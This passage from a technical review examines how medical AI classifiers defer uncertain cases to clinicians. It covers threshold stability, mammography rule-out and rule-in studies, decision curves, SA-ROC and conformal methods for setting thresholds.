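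The consequences of each decision also differ between patients with the same suspected disease. De Rooij and colleagues describe a South African study that asked doctors what they would do for hypothetical patients with HIV and possible tuberculosis. For one test, the answers implied that doctors should use it on stable inpatients whose chance of tuberculosis was between 8.2% and 97%, and on unstable inpatients whose chance was between 0.08% and 23%. A single deferral band for all inpatients would suit neither group.

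Even the relative harm of leaving a case untreated and treating someone needlessly is in dispute. For tuberculosis, calculations from the harms of the disease and its treatment put the threshold for treating at about a 2% to 3% chance of disease, but most doctors say they would not treat below 20% to 50%. The calculated thresholds imply that an untreated case is 32 to 49 times as bad as a needless treatment, compared with one to four times for the doctors' thresholds.

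### How quickly sensitivity changes with the threshold

The following calculation uses only the definition of sensitivity and does not come from a published study. Let f1(x) be the density of scores among ill patients, so that a share δ × f1(x) of these patients have scores in a narrow range of width δ around x.

With a single threshold t, sensitivity is the share of ill patients who score above t. Raising the threshold by a small amount δ changes the ill patients who score between t and t + δ from positive to negative, which lowers sensitivity by δ × f1(t), where f1 is the probability density of ill patients' scores.

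Now suppose the classifier defers on scores between a and b, and clinicians detect a share h of the ill patients they receive. Sensitivity is the share of ill patients above b, plus h times the share between a and b. If both edges rise by δ, two groups of ill patients are affected:

- At the lower edge, a share δ × f1(a) leaves the queue and gets a negative call. Clinicians would have detected a fraction h of them, so sensitivity falls by δ × h × f1(a).
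- At the upper edge, a share δ × f1(b) loses its automatic positive call and joins the queue. Clinicians miss a fraction 1 − h of them, so sensitivity falls by δ × (1 − h) × f1(b).

The total rate of change is:

h × f1(a) + (1 − h) × f1(b)

This is a weighted average of the densities at the two edges. The band reduces threshold dependence when this average is smaller than f1(t), the density at the threshold it replaces. With good clinicians, nearly all the weight falls on the lower edge, a, so the band works best when few ill patients have scores near a.

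Suppose scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0 for healthy patients and 2 for ill patients. A single threshold at 1 gives a sensitivity and a specificity of 84%, and raising it lowers sensitivity at a rate of 0.242 per unit of score. If clinicians instead decide the cases scoring from 0 to 2, and detect 90% of the ill patients among them, raising both ends of that band together lowers sensitivity at a rate of 0.9 × 0.054 + 0.1 × 0.399 = 0.088, a little over a third as much.

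Deferring any large group of patients would produce part of that improvement, because clinicians' decisions do not depend on the threshold. A fair comparison is with random deferral, in which the hospital sends clinicians a randomly chosen 47.7% of patients, the same share that the band from 0 to 2 covers, and the classifier decides the rest with its single threshold. The next table shows the results when every threshold is 0.3 too high.

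| Arrangement | Intended sensitivity | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Single threshold | 84.1% | 8.3 |
| Random deferral of 47.7% | 86.9% | 4.4 |
| Deferral band from 0 to 2 | 93.0% | 3.1 |

Deferral cuts the drop by 5.2 points, but random deferral would cut it by 4.0. About three quarters of the extra stability therefore comes from giving clinicians nearly half of the patients. Using the band to select those patients matters more for the level of sensitivity, which is 6 points higher than with random deferral. Steadier results after deferral are thus little evidence of the quality of the classifier's uncertainty score unless the study compares them with random deferral at the same rate.

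Narrower bands offer less protection. The rates below again assume clinicians who detect 90% of the ill patients they see.

| Band | Share deferred | Rate with the band | Rate with random deferral |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.242 | 0.242 |
| 0.8 to 1.2 | 9.7% | 0.204 | 0.219 |
| 0.5 to 1.5 | 24.2% | 0.152 | 0.183 |
| 0 to 2 | 47.7% | 0.088 | 0.126 |

The band's position matters as much as its width. A band from 1 to 3 gives a rate of 0.242 however good the clinicians are, because the density of ill patients at both edges equals the density at the old threshold. This band still defers the patients above the old threshold to clinicians, but those just below it are as exposed to a shift as before.

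Deferral can also increase threshold dependence. For small shifts, the band from 0 to 2 makes sensitivity less stable than a single threshold if clinicians detect less than about 46% of the ill patients they receive. Many ill patients score close to 2, and when the upper edge rises past them, they go from a certain positive call to a clinician who will probably miss their disease. For the narrower bands in the table, the break-even point is close to 50%. Detection rates this low are plausible because the deferred cases are the hard ones, and a radiologist's average sensitivity over all patients does not apply to them.

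Specificity follows the same pattern with the edges reversed. If clinicians clear a share s of the healthy patients they see, and f0 is the density of scores among healthy patients, specificity changes at the rate (1 − s) × f0(a) + s × f0(b). With s at 0.9, the rate in the example is again 0.088. Deferral to accurate clinicians therefore makes sensitivity less dependent on the threshold when few ill patients score near the lower edge, and does the same for specificity when few healthy patients score near the upper edge.

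### Instability in the workload

A shift that barely affects sensitivity can still change how many cases clinicians must read. In the example, with 10% of patients ill, a shift that leaves the thresholds 0.3 too high reduces the deferral rate from 47.7% to 39.2%, and an equal shift in the other direction raises it to 55.3%. Among 10,000 patients, clinicians would read about 3,900 cases after the first shift and 5,500 after the second.

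The deferral rate changes by the difference between the densities of all patients at the two edges. Most patients are healthy and many of them score near 0, so far more patients cross the lower edge than the upper one. For small shifts, the deferral rate changes about three times as fast as sensitivity. Deferral therefore removes some of the hospital's uncertainty about missed diseases but adds uncertainty about staffing. This is usually worthwhile, provided that clinicians can absorb the extra cases without reading less carefully.

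A hospital would struggle to plan its staffing around a deferral rate that is hard to control, a problem that arose in experiments on glaucoma images. *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (2025) reports that slight changes in the deferral costs greatly changed the deferral rate of models that learned when to defer. Another method, based on Bayesian neural networks, produced uncertainty estimates so small that fine control of the deferral rate would have required thresholds specified to the fourth or fifth decimal place.

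### When clinicians and the classifier miss the same patients

The derivation assumes that clinicians detect the same share h of ill patients at every score, but a tumour that is hard for a classifier to detect may also be hard for a radiologist to detect. If clinicians' sensitivity is h(a) at the lower edge and h(b) at the upper edge, the rate of change becomes h(a) × f1(a) + [1 − h(b)] × f1(b). With sensitivities of 80% at the lower edge and 95% at the upper edge, the rate in the example falls from 0.088 to 0.063. It falls because the patients who leave the bottom of the queue were less likely to benefit from it, and illness in those who enter at the top is easy for clinicians to detect.

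Shared misses therefore make results steadier, but not necessarily better. The extreme case is a rule-out system, which has no upper edge, so clinicians read every case above the lower edge. The rate of change is then h(a) × f1(a), which would fall to zero if the clinician missed every case of disease.

Mastrianni, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics*, work out how agreement between reader and AI affects accuracy. Suppose the AI detects 90% of cancers and the radiologist 80%. A rule-out system recalls a patient with cancer only if both detect it, while a rule-in system recalls the patient if either does.

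| Relation between their misses | Sensitivity with rule-out | Sensitivity with rule-in |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist misses every cancer the AI misses | 80% | 90% |
| Their misses are independent | 72% | 98% |
| They never miss the same cancer | 70% | 100% |

Agreement between the AI and the radiologist about women with cancer helps rule-out but hurts rule-in. For healthy women, the effects are reversed. Rule-out produces a false alarm only if both raise one, so it works best when they raise false alarms about different women. Rule-in works best when they raise them about the same women.

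Mastrianni and colleagues prove this for whole ROC curves. They fix the AI's threshold, vary the radiologist's, and link the two sets of scores with copulas, which are functions that join two distributions with a chosen degree of correlation. They measure accuracy as the area under the part of the ROC curve that can be reached with the AI's threshold fixed, and the result holds for several common families of copula. A deferral band combines rule-out below a with rule-in above b, so correlation has opposing effects on its accuracy, and the theorems do not establish which effect is larger.

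Mastrianni and colleagues then checked the theory against mammograms from the EMBED dataset, collected at Emory University. The test set had 119 images with cancer and 271 without. The AI, a runner-up in a 2023 public competition, was weaker than the radiologists, with an AUC of 0.789 against an estimated 0.847. The radiologists alone had a sensitivity of 76.3% and a specificity of 76.8%. The researchers took the radiologists' original decisions, changed each one to negative if the AI's score was below a rule-out threshold, and recalculated the results for three thresholds. The "independent" column below is the AI's sensitivity multiplied by the radiologists'.

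| AI's own sensitivity | AI's own specificity | Joint sensitivity | Joint sensitivity if independent | Joint specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72.3% | 70% | 62.2% | 55.2% | 93.4% |
| 85% | 50% | 69.7% | 64.9% | 88.2% |
| 98% | 10% | 76.5% | 74.8% | 78.2% |

Across the three thresholds, the AI's own sensitivity varies by 25.7 percentage points, but the joint sensitivity by only 14.3. If the AI and the radiologists missed cancers independently, the joint sensitivity would vary by 19.6 points. The correlation between their scores was 0.40 for images with cancer and 0.09 for the others, so the independence assumption fits badly for sensitivity but well for specificity. Here too, much of the difference between thresholds shows up in workload. In ordinary screening, where cancer is rare, the share of images ruled out is close to the AI's specificity, so radiologists would read about 30% of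 the images at the strictest setting and 90% at the most lenient.

In the same data, h varies with the AI's score. The radiologists detected about 86% of the cancers that scored above the highest threshold, 59% of those between the highest and middle thresholds, and 52% of those between the middle and lowest. Across the whole zone between the highest and lowest thresholds, they detected about 56%. A hospital that planned a deferral band there using the radiologists' overall sensitivity of 76% would overestimate how many cancers they would detect. But the estimate for this zone is based on only about 31 cancer images.

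The recalculation has other limits. It assumes that radiologists would keep the same thresholds when the AI removes the easy negatives. Mastrianni and colleagues call this unlikely, because radiologists change their thresholds when cancer becomes more or less common among the images they read. They also raised the share of cancer images to about 30%, and the radiologists' coarse rating scale makes the correlations rough. The radiologists' AUC is estimated from a single operating point by assuming that their curve has the same shape as the AI's. Removing images can only lower sensitivity, but the joint sensitivity of 76.5% is slightly above the radiologists' own 76.3%, so the two figures cannot come from exactly the same calculation.

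In a Swedish dataset of 873 women with cancer and 7,850 without, the overlap was greater. The correlation for cancers was 0.67, and the AI had an AUC of 0.91, against an estimated 0.85 for one radiologist. Mastrianni and colleagues set the AI to rule out half of the healthy women. In each of four breast-density groups, the joint sensitivity fell by at most 0.2 percentage points, while specificity rose by 4.3 to 7.1 points. Sensitivity fell so little because the AI ruled out almost no cancers that the radiologist had detected. But the radiologist had detected only 66% of all cancers, counting those diagnosed up to two years later, and a rule-out system cannot recover the rest.

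The only test of a full deferral band, by Mastrianni and colleagues, used a Dutch reader study of 150 women, half of them with cancer. The AI was Transpara 2.1, the newer version in the Norwegian comparison, and the radiologist was close to the median of the 12 in the study. The AI cleared the lowest-scoring 55% of healthy women and recalled everyone who scored above the level exceeded by 5% of healthy women. The radiologist decided the rest. The combination did better than the radiologist alone but worse than the AI alone. When the AI is much better than the reader, deferring to that reader lowers accuracy, even if it makes the result less dependent on the threshold.

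Fan and colleagues point out that when researchers replay a rule-out system on old decisions, sensitivity can only fall or stay the same and specificity can only rise or stay the same. These recalculations are therefore almost bound to be ambiguous without a cost ratio. In one American dataset, adding rule-out changed sensitivity from 90.6% to 90.1% and specificity from 93.5% to 94.2%. With cancer in 0.7% of cases, that means about 3.5 more missed cancers and 695 fewer false alarms per 100,000 mammograms. At a ratio of 162, the missed cancers count as much as 567 false alarms, which leaves a small net gain that Fan and colleagues found was not statistically significant.

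### When confidence ranks the errors badly

A deferral band raises the accuracy of the remaining decisions only if the classifier is wrong more often inside the band than outside it. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares real classifiers with a perfect ordering, in which the classifier would defer all of its errors before any correct answer. In the hypothetical screening programme, a perfect ordering would have placed all 520 of the classifier's errors among the 834 people it deferred, but the actual band contained only 314 of them.

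Rabanser and Papernot trace this gap to ambiguous data, models that are too simple, uncertainty scores that rank cases in the wrong order, small test samples and distribution shift. A better uncertainty score directly addresses only the ranking problem.

*The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) gives the exact condition under which raising the confidence cut-off never lowers the accuracy of the remaining decisions. There must be no "inversion zones", meaning ranges of confidence in which the classifier is right more often than it is above them. This follows because the accuracy above a low cut-off is a weighted average of the accuracy above a higher cut-off and the accuracy between the two. If the decisions in between are more accurate, removing them lowers the average. For example, a classifier might be right in 95% of cases with confidence between 0.7 and 0.9 but in only 90% of those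 above 0.9. If the two groups are the same size, raising the cut-off from 0.7 to 0.9 reduces accuracy from 92.5% to 90%.

Doku acknowledges that the condition requires little more than that "confidence means what it should". In practice, it is useful as a test. Before letting the classifier defer, a hospital with some confirmed diagnoses can sort its cases into ranges of confidence and look for inversions, although a range with few cases may show one by chance. Like selective risk, the test leaves out the clinicians' decisions.

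The condition held on 10,000 hospital stays from MIMIC-IV, an American database of patient records, where the task was to assign each stay to one of 12 care pathways. Accuracy rose steadily from 23% in the lowest range of confidence to 94% in the highest. But the classifier was right in only 35% of all cases, so even with this orderly ranking it had to defer 92% of them to reach 86% accuracy on the rest.

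The condition failed on film ratings when Doku trained a model on earlier ratings and tested it on later ones. The confidence score was based on how many ratings the model had for each viewer and film. Abstaining on the least certain 10% of predictions reduced the typical error from 1.027 to 1.021 rating points, but abstaining on 25% raised it to 1.035. The number of past ratings did not indicate whose tastes had changed. Resetting the thresholds on recent data did not help either, because the score ranked the predictions in the wrong order. Disagreement among five separately trained models worked better, reducing the error from 1.024 to 1.001, although the error rose slightly at one point as abstention increased. The evidence for failure comes mainly from this one non-medical dataset, but a hospital whose patients or equipment have changed could face the same problem, and new thresholds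 would not fix it.

Confidence can also rank errors well on average but badly within a group of patients. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, study the margin, which equals the classifier's confidence when it is right and minus its confidence when it is wrong. They prove that if the margins are spread symmetrically and meet a further condition on their shape, more abstention raises accuracy when it starts above 50% and lowers it when it starts below 50%. For instance, if the margins follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1, abstaining whenever confidence is below 1 raises accuracy from 69% to 82%. With a mean of −0.5, the same rule lowers accuracy from 31% to 18%, because the most confident answers are most often wrong.

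A classifier with high overall accuracy can be less than 50% accurate in a small group if it has learned a misleading shortcut. Jones and colleagues give the example of pleural effusion, fluid around the lung, which doctors often treat with a chest tube. A classifier can learn to rely on the tube in the X-ray and then miss the effusion in patients without one, who may not have been diagnosed yet. On a chest X-ray dataset chosen for this problem, more abstention raised average accuracy, but accuracy in the group where the classifier did worst sometimes rose and sometimes fell. Accuracy in that group would have been higher if the same numbers of right and wrong answers had been spread at random across all patients.

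## Choosing thresholds when prevalence, costs and data are uncertain

To calculate the edges of a deferral band, a hospital needs to know how serious each type of error is, how common the disease is and how the model scores its own patients. It seldom knows any of these exactly, and a few hundred local patients give only a rough estimate of the score distribution. Several methods of setting thresholds account for this uncertainty, but each covers only some kinds.

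### Averaging over possible costs and prevalences

One approach is to calculate the loss for each threshold under every plausible condition and choose the threshold with the lowest average. If a missed disease is r times as bad as a false alarm, the expected loss per patient is:

loss = r × prevalence × (1 − sensitivity) + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)

In the hypothetical screening programme, thresholds of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 miss 10, 30 and 60 ill people and raise 980, 490 and 196 false alarms. The best of the three depends only on r multiplied by the odds of disease. It is 0.7 if that product is below 0.2, 0.5 if the product is between 0.2 and 0.5, and 0.3 if the product is above 0.5. Doubling the prevalence of a rare disease therefore has almost the same effect on the choice of threshold as doubling r, provided sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

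Suppose prevalence is 2% and a committee can agree only that r is between 5 and 50. The losses below are totals for all 10,000 people, in units of one false alarm. The average treats every value of r in the range as equally likely.

| Threshold | Loss if r is 5 | Loss if r is 50 | Average loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1,030 | 1,480 | 1,255 | 534 |
| 0.5 | 640 | 1,990 | 1,315 | 510 |
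| 0.7 | 496 | 3,196 | 1,846 | 1,716 |

A threshold of 0.3 has the best average. The last column is for a more cautious method, minimax regret, which selects the threshold whose largest regret is smallest, here 0.5. Regret is the extra loss compared with the best choice the committee could have made if it had known the true r. *Regret Minimizing Equilibria and Mechanisms for Games with Strict Type Uncertainty* (2012) defines regret for a decision-maker who knows only that the user's preferences lie within some set, and *Robust Forecasting* (2020) applies the same idea to a set of possible probability distributions.

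Both methods can be fragile. The average depends on the unit of loss. If the committee measures loss in missed diseases instead of false alarms, a false alarm counts as between 1/50 and 1/5 of a missed disease. Over the same range of r, that fraction averages about 1/20, and the best threshold becomes 0.5. Minimax regret gives 0.5 in either unit and needs no probabilities, but it is very sensitive to the ends of the range. Raising the upper limit from 50 to 52 would change the chosen threshold to 0.3.

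Uncertain prevalence can also be a reason to defer. *Classification Under Uncertainty* (2020), on antibody tests, proposes expressing prevalence as an interval, for instance at the start of a pandemic, when it varies widely between regions. Some test results then fall into a third class, in which no meaningful decision is possible without more information. In the screening programme, suppose r is 20 and prevalence is between 1% and 4%. A positive call then has the lower expected loss when the chance of disease is above 4.8%. For people who score above 0.5, the chance is above that level at every prevalence in the interval, and for people who score below 0.3, it is always below. For those between 0.3 and 0.5, the chance ranges from 2.0% to 7.7%, so the right call depends on the prevalence. A clinician's reading could help these people, but better data on local prevalence would shrink the group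 without taking clinicians' time.

### Net benefit and decision curves

Decision curve analysis, which Vickers and Elkin introduced in 2006, leaves the disagreement about costs open and shows how much it matters. It starts from the single probability threshold that a given cost ratio implies, p = 1 ÷ (1 + r). For n patients:

net benefit = true positives ÷ n − (false positives ÷ n) × p ÷ (1 − p)

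A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold probability p for each strategy, including recalling everyone and recalling nobody. Recalling nobody has a net benefit of zero. The net benefit figures for the screening programme are in true positives per 10,000 people.

| r | p | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.7 | Recall everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16.7% | −6 | 72 | 101 | −1,760 |
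| 10 | 9.1% | 92 | 121 | 120 | −780 |
| 20 | 4.8% | 141 | 146 | 130 | −290 |
| 30 | 3.2% | 157 | 154 | 133 | −127 |
| 50 | 2.0% | 170 | 160 | 136 | 4 |

If everyone on the committee puts r between 20 and 30, they don't need to settle whether 0.3 or 0.5 is the better threshold, because the two differ by at most five true positives per 10,000 people. For the same reason, some shifts in the scores would do little harm. If a new scanner added 0.2 to every score, a programme with a threshold of 0.5 would get the results it previously got at 0.3, which are about as good at these cost ratios. With r at 5, the same shift would reduce net benefit from 72 to −6, which is worse than recalling nobody.

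Thresholds with similar net benefit can produce very different workloads. The programme recalls 1,170 people at a threshold of 0.3 and 660 at 0.5. Even where the curve is flat, net benefit can fall if the model ranks patients less accurately. With r at 25, if blurred images pushed the scores of 30 ill people from above 0.7 to below 0.3, net benefit at a threshold of 0.5 would fall from 150 to 120. The calculation also needs data with a realistic prevalence. To apply it to a deferral band, an analyst has to include the clinicians' decisions and subtract a cost for their time.

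### Reliability targets and SA-ROC

Many hospitals would find it easier to state how reliable an automatic decision must be than to put a price on a missed cancer. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Defining operational safety in clinical artificial intelligence systems*, build a method on such targets, which they call the Safety-Aware Receiver Operating Characteristic, or SA-ROC. The hospital sets a minimum positive predictive value for automatic positive calls and a minimum negative predictive value for automatic negative calls. The method then tries every score in a local dataset as a cut-off and divides the scale into three zones:

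- The rule-in zone starts at the lowest cut-off for which the patients at or above it, taken together, meet the target for positive predictive value.
- The rule-out zone ends at the highest cut-off for which the patients below it, taken together, meet the target for negative predictive value.
- The grey zone contains the remaining scores, and clinicians review every case in it.

Because the targets apply to the average across a zone, patients near an edge can be at much higher risk than the zone as a whole. With a 99.5% target for negative predictive value, the screening programme would rule out everyone who scores below 0.5, since 99.7% of them are healthy, even though 4% of those who score between 0.3 and 0.5 are ill. Edges calculated from costs avoid this problem because they depend on the risk of the patient at the edge.

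Kim and colleagues measure the size of the grey zone by the deferral rate, which is the share of patients in it, and by the Gray Zone Area. The Gray Zone Area is the false positive rate at the rule-out edge multiplied by one minus the sensitivity at the rule-in edge. In simulations with 5,000 ill and 5,000 healthy patients, two models had the same AUC of 0.960, but their Gray Zone Areas were 0.709 and 0.344 when both targets were 100%. The deferral rate is more useful for planning staffing because the Gray Zone Area does not account for prevalence.

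In their main test, Kim and colleagues ran two commercial mammography products, both cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration, on 1,000 screening mammograms, 400 with cancer and 600 without. The first product had the higher AUC (0.928, against 0.882 for the second), and its grey zone shrank faster when the targets were below 95%. At 100%, where the rule-out zone could not contain any cancers, the second product ruled out more mammograms, 290 (29.0%) against 167 (16.7%), a difference of 123 (95% confidence interval 87 to 150). The products also disagreed about which mammograms to rule out. Of the 330 that at least one product ruled out, both ruled out only 127.

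This supports the claim that a higher AUC does not guarantee a larger rule-out zone, but it is weak evidence about which product is better. With a 100% target, the rule-out zone ends at the score of the lowest-scoring cancer, so a single mammogram determines the result for each product. One more cancer with a very low score could have reversed the order again. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that thresholds in the sparse tails of the scores can be unstable and that their bootstrap intervals may not fully reflect this. A bootstrap repeats the analysis on random resamples of the same patients, so it can never include a cancer that scores lower than the lowest one in the data.

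Kim and colleagues also measured the original radiologists' accuracy in each zone. It was lowest in the rule-out zone, where the radiologists had often flagged healthy women as suspicious, and above 98% in the strictest rule-in zone. Both the radiologists and the AI struggled in the grey zone. Accuracy means specificity in the strictest rule-out zone, which contains only healthy women, and sensitivity in the strictest rule-in zone, which contains only women with cancer. The low accuracy in the rule-out zone is encouraging, since an AI that clears these women would prevent false alarms. However, the sample would exaggerate this benefit if it included an unusually large share of healthy women whom radiologists had recalled.

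The 40% prevalence is a more serious problem, because predictive values depend on prevalence. Suppose a rule-in zone just meets a 95% target for positive predictive value in this dataset. If 0.7% of women have cancer, as in ordinary screening, and the distributions of scores among women with and without cancer stay the same, that value falls to about 17%. The negative predictive value of a rule-out zone would rise from 95% to 99.9%. But a 95% target for negative predictive value would be meaningless at that prevalence, because ruling out every woman without reading her mammogram would achieve 99.3%.

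Prevalence also changes the size of the rule-out zone. Mastrianni and colleagues give a formula for the share of patients an AI rules out:

share ruled out = (1 − prevalence) × specificity + prevalence × (1 − sensitivity)

At 0.7% prevalence, the two products would rule out about 28% and 48% of women, so the figures of 16.7% and 29.0% understate the share that could be ruled out. Kim and colleagues simulated prevalences from 1% to 40% by keeping the 600 women without cancer and drawing cancers at random. At 1%, the sample contains only about six cancers, too few to set a strict threshold.

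A deferral band is not necessarily more stable than a single threshold. It has two edges to estimate, and stricter targets move both into score ranges with few patients. When the targets are 100%, the lowest-scoring cancer sets one edge and the highest-scoring healthy woman sets the other, so one wrong diagnosis in the dataset could move either edge a long way.

### Guarantees from a limited sample

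Conformal methods allow for the size of the sample when they set a threshold. To rule patients out while missing at most a share α of the ill, a hospital could proceed as follows:

1. Collect n local patients with the disease whose data the developer did not use for training.
2. Sort their scores from lowest to highest.
3. Multiply α by n + 1 and round down to get a whole number, k.
4. Set the threshold at the k-th lowest score and rule out only the patients below it.

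With 200 ill patients and an α of 5%, k is 10, so the threshold is the tenth-lowest score and nine of the 200 fall below it. A new ill patient from the same population is equally likely to take any of the 201 places in the combined ranking. Only the lowest 10 places are below the threshold, so the chance of a miss is 10/201, just under 5%. By the same reasoning, a threshold at the lowest score among 400 cancers, as in the strictest SA-ROC setting, would still miss about one new cancer in 401.

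This guarantee assumes exchangeability, which means that the order of the patients, including the new one, carries no information. *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that exchangeability makes every rank equally likely, whatever the distribution of the data. The classifier doesn't have to be good or well calibrated, although a poor one will rule out few people. A new scanner or a different mix of patients breaks the assumption, and the guarantee then no longer holds.

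*Conformal Risk Control* (2022) extends the method to other losses between fixed limits, as long as a more cautious threshold can never increase the loss. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, gives the rule for losses between 0 and 1, which is to choose the least cautious threshold for which:

(sum of the losses of the n patients) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ α − 1 ÷ (n + 1)

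The rule in effect assumes the next patient will have the worst possible loss. With 200 ill patients and an α of 5%, it allows nine misses, as before.

The guarantee holds on average over many samples and patients. *Design-based conformal prediction* (2023) points out that it does not apply to a specific new case, so a hospital could meet a 5% limit overall and still miss a far higher share of cancers in women with dense breasts. A hospital's threshold can also miss too many cases by chance. If many hospitals each set a threshold using 200 ill patients, about one in 20 would have a true miss rate of nearly 8% or more. To be 95% confident that its miss rate is below 5%, a hospital can allow only four misses among the 200 instead of nine, so it rules out disease in fewer people.

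A strict limit on the miss rate requires many confirmed cases. With n confirmed cases, the lowest miss rate the method can guarantee while still ruling out some patients is 1 ÷ (n + 1). The 73 cancers from the eight-week London trial of Google's classifier would support a limit of 1.4%, and a limit of 0.1% would require 999 cancers.

### Guarantees for the decided cases

Selective risk is harder to control than the miss rate, because deferring more cases changes both the number of errors and the number of decisions. Deferring cases that the classifier would have got right raises its selective risk. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) identifies this changing denominator as the main difficulty. *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (2026) distinguishes the risk per decided case from the total risk over all decided cases.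 The total is easier to control, because deferring more cases never adds to the classifier's own errors.

Angelopoulos assigns a loss of 1 to a wrong decision, 0 to a right one and α to a deferral. The average loss is at most α exactly when selective risk is at most α. This resembles Chow's rule with a deferral cost of α, but the standard guarantee no longer holds, because deferring a correct decision raises the loss from 0 to α. Angelopoulos instead proves a limit that depends on how stable the threshold is:

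selective risk ≤ α + 2 × max(α, 1 − α) × K ÷ (n + 1)

To find K, an analyst removes each patient in turn and records the largest number of places the threshold moves in the confidence ranking. The formula uses the expected value of K, which the analyst can estimate with a bootstrap. With 1,000 patients and an α of 5%, a K of 5 gives a limit of about 6%, while a K of 50 gives 14.5%. K tends to be smaller when confidence ranks the errors well, so a poor uncertainty score also weakens the guarantee. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) shows that approximate control is still possible when the sample is large relative to the number of candidate thresholds.

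*Conformal Triage for Medical Imaging AI Deployment* (Angelopoulos, Pomerantz and colleagues, 2024) used a related method to set both edges of an abstention band for head CT scans from Massachusetts General Hospital. The method accepts a candidate edge only if the upper confidence limit on its error rate meets the target. The researchers set the edges on 3,000 of 9,122 scans and tested them on the rest. With targets of 90% for positive predictive value and 95% for negative predictive value, the classifier abstained on 14% of scans. Compared with a single threshold with the same negative predictive value, false positives fell from 233 to 8, or from 45% of positive calls to 5%. These percentages imply that correct positive calls fell too, from about 285 to about 150, so the band also kept many abnormal scans from being called positive automatically.

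The method missed its target for negative predictive value on another 827 scans from the same hospital. A senior neuroradiologist had labelled these scans with particular care, while the labels in the larger set came from the text of routine reports. Angelopoulos and colleagues blame the larger set's higher share of negative labels, partly because routine reports are more likely to miss abnormalities. A conformal guarantee covers agreement with the labels in the sample, so a threshold based on labels that miss disease will miss it too. A hospital might still want such a method instead of manual thresholds, because an expert's hand-designed rule had a positive predictive value of 92% on the carefully labelled scans but only 70% on the larger set.

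Angelopoulos and colleagues warn that very strict targets gave unstable results. In one case, abstention fell to 4.9% when the target for positive predictive value rose to 95%, but the scores from each slice of the scan were also combined differently.

Other conformal methods control errors among the cases selected for action. StratCP, described in Zitnik Lab's *Act or Defer*, limits the expected share of false positives among patients selected for immediate action and defers the rest. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) uses one threshold to decide which cases to accept and another to decide how many possible diagnoses to list for each. When the only options are "ill" and "healthy", listing both is the same as abstaining.

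### Penalizing unstable thresholds

Debeaupuis (2025), in *Hierarchical biomarker thresholding*, treats instability as a cost in its own right. The method is for classifiers that score many cells or image patches and combine them into one score per patient. It starts from an upper limit on the loss at a new hospital:

loss at the new hospital ≤ loss on validation patients + sampling error + shift + instability

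The shift term covers how the hospitals differ in prevalence and in their score distributions at the threshold. Differences elsewhere on the scale don't matter because they don't change any decisions. The instability term is large when a small error in the threshold could cause a large change in loss.

To estimate instability, the method resamples the patients 200 times, chooses a new threshold each time and measures how far the thresholds spread. It then calculates how much the loss could change if the threshold moved that far, and adds the result to the validation loss as a penalty. Debeaupuis also reports a flip rate, the share of decisions that would change with a threshold from a different resample. The method uses the flip rate only as a diagnostic and does not minimize it directly.

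The comparison below weights both types of error equally, so the loss is an error rate. The tissue images are from a public dataset for detecting the spread of cancer, and the heart recordings are electrocardiograms (ECGs).

| Method | Tissue: error rate | Tissue: flip rate | ECG: error rate | ECG: flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest validation loss | 12.2% | 8.4% | 18.2% | 11.8% |
| At least 95% sensitivity | 14.1% | 10.7% | 19.6% | 13.7% |
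| New method without its penalty | 12.5% | 8.9% | 18.7% | 12.6% |
| New method | 9.6% | 6.1% | 15.2% | 9.1% |

The penalty seems to help, but the evidence for an improvement is modest because the error rates have standard errors of 1.2 to 1.9 percentage points. The strict sensitivity target gave the highest flip rates, consistent with the instability of strict targets elsewhere. The ECG data came from only 92 patients in one database, which Debeaupuis split in two to simulate two hospitals.

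In the formal version of the method, the penalty is also the same for every threshold on a given set of scores, so it can favour a more stable way of producing scores but can't move the threshold to a safer place on the same scores. An illustration in the paper lets the penalty vary with the threshold, which would be closer to what a hospital with one purchased classifier needs. Debeaupuis also notes that the bootstrap can fail when several thresholds are about equally good, that more images per patient can't make up for too few patients, and that no threshold can correct a change in how the classifier ranks patients.

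### When reviewers have limited time

A deferral band is useful only if clinicians have time to read the cases in it. Suppose each reading in the screening programme takes three minutes and readers have 30 hours for every 10,000 participants. They can read 600 cases, so the deferral rate cannot exceed 6%. The band from 0.3 to 0.7 contains 834 people and would take almost 42 hours. The table assumes that clinicians detect 90% of the ill people they see and clear 90% of the healthy ones. It uses one false alarm as the unit of loss, sets r to 20, and does not count the reading itself as a loss.

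| Band | Cases to read | Hours | Missed | False alarms | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, threshold at 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 490 | 1,090 |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 510 | 25.5 | 12 | 539 | 779 |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 324 | 16.2 | 33 | 225 | 885 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 834 | 41.7 | 15 | 274 | 574 |

Of the two bands that fit, the lower one has the smaller loss when r is above about 15. When r is lower than that, the readers' time is better spent on people who score between 0.5 and 0.7, most of whom are false alarms. The widest band would require 324 more readings than the lower one and reduce the loss by the equivalent of 205 false alarms. Extra staff would therefore be worthwhile if a reading costs less than about 0.6 times as much as a false alarm.

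SA-ROC can include such a limit. A hospital fixes any two of three quantities (the two reliability targets and the deferral rate), and the method finds the best achievable value for the third. Alternatively, the hospital can assign a value to each kind of right and wrong decision and to a deferral, and the method searches for the pair of thresholds with the highest total value. When Kim and colleagues treated a missed cancer as unacceptable, the best policy did not rule out cancer in any patient.

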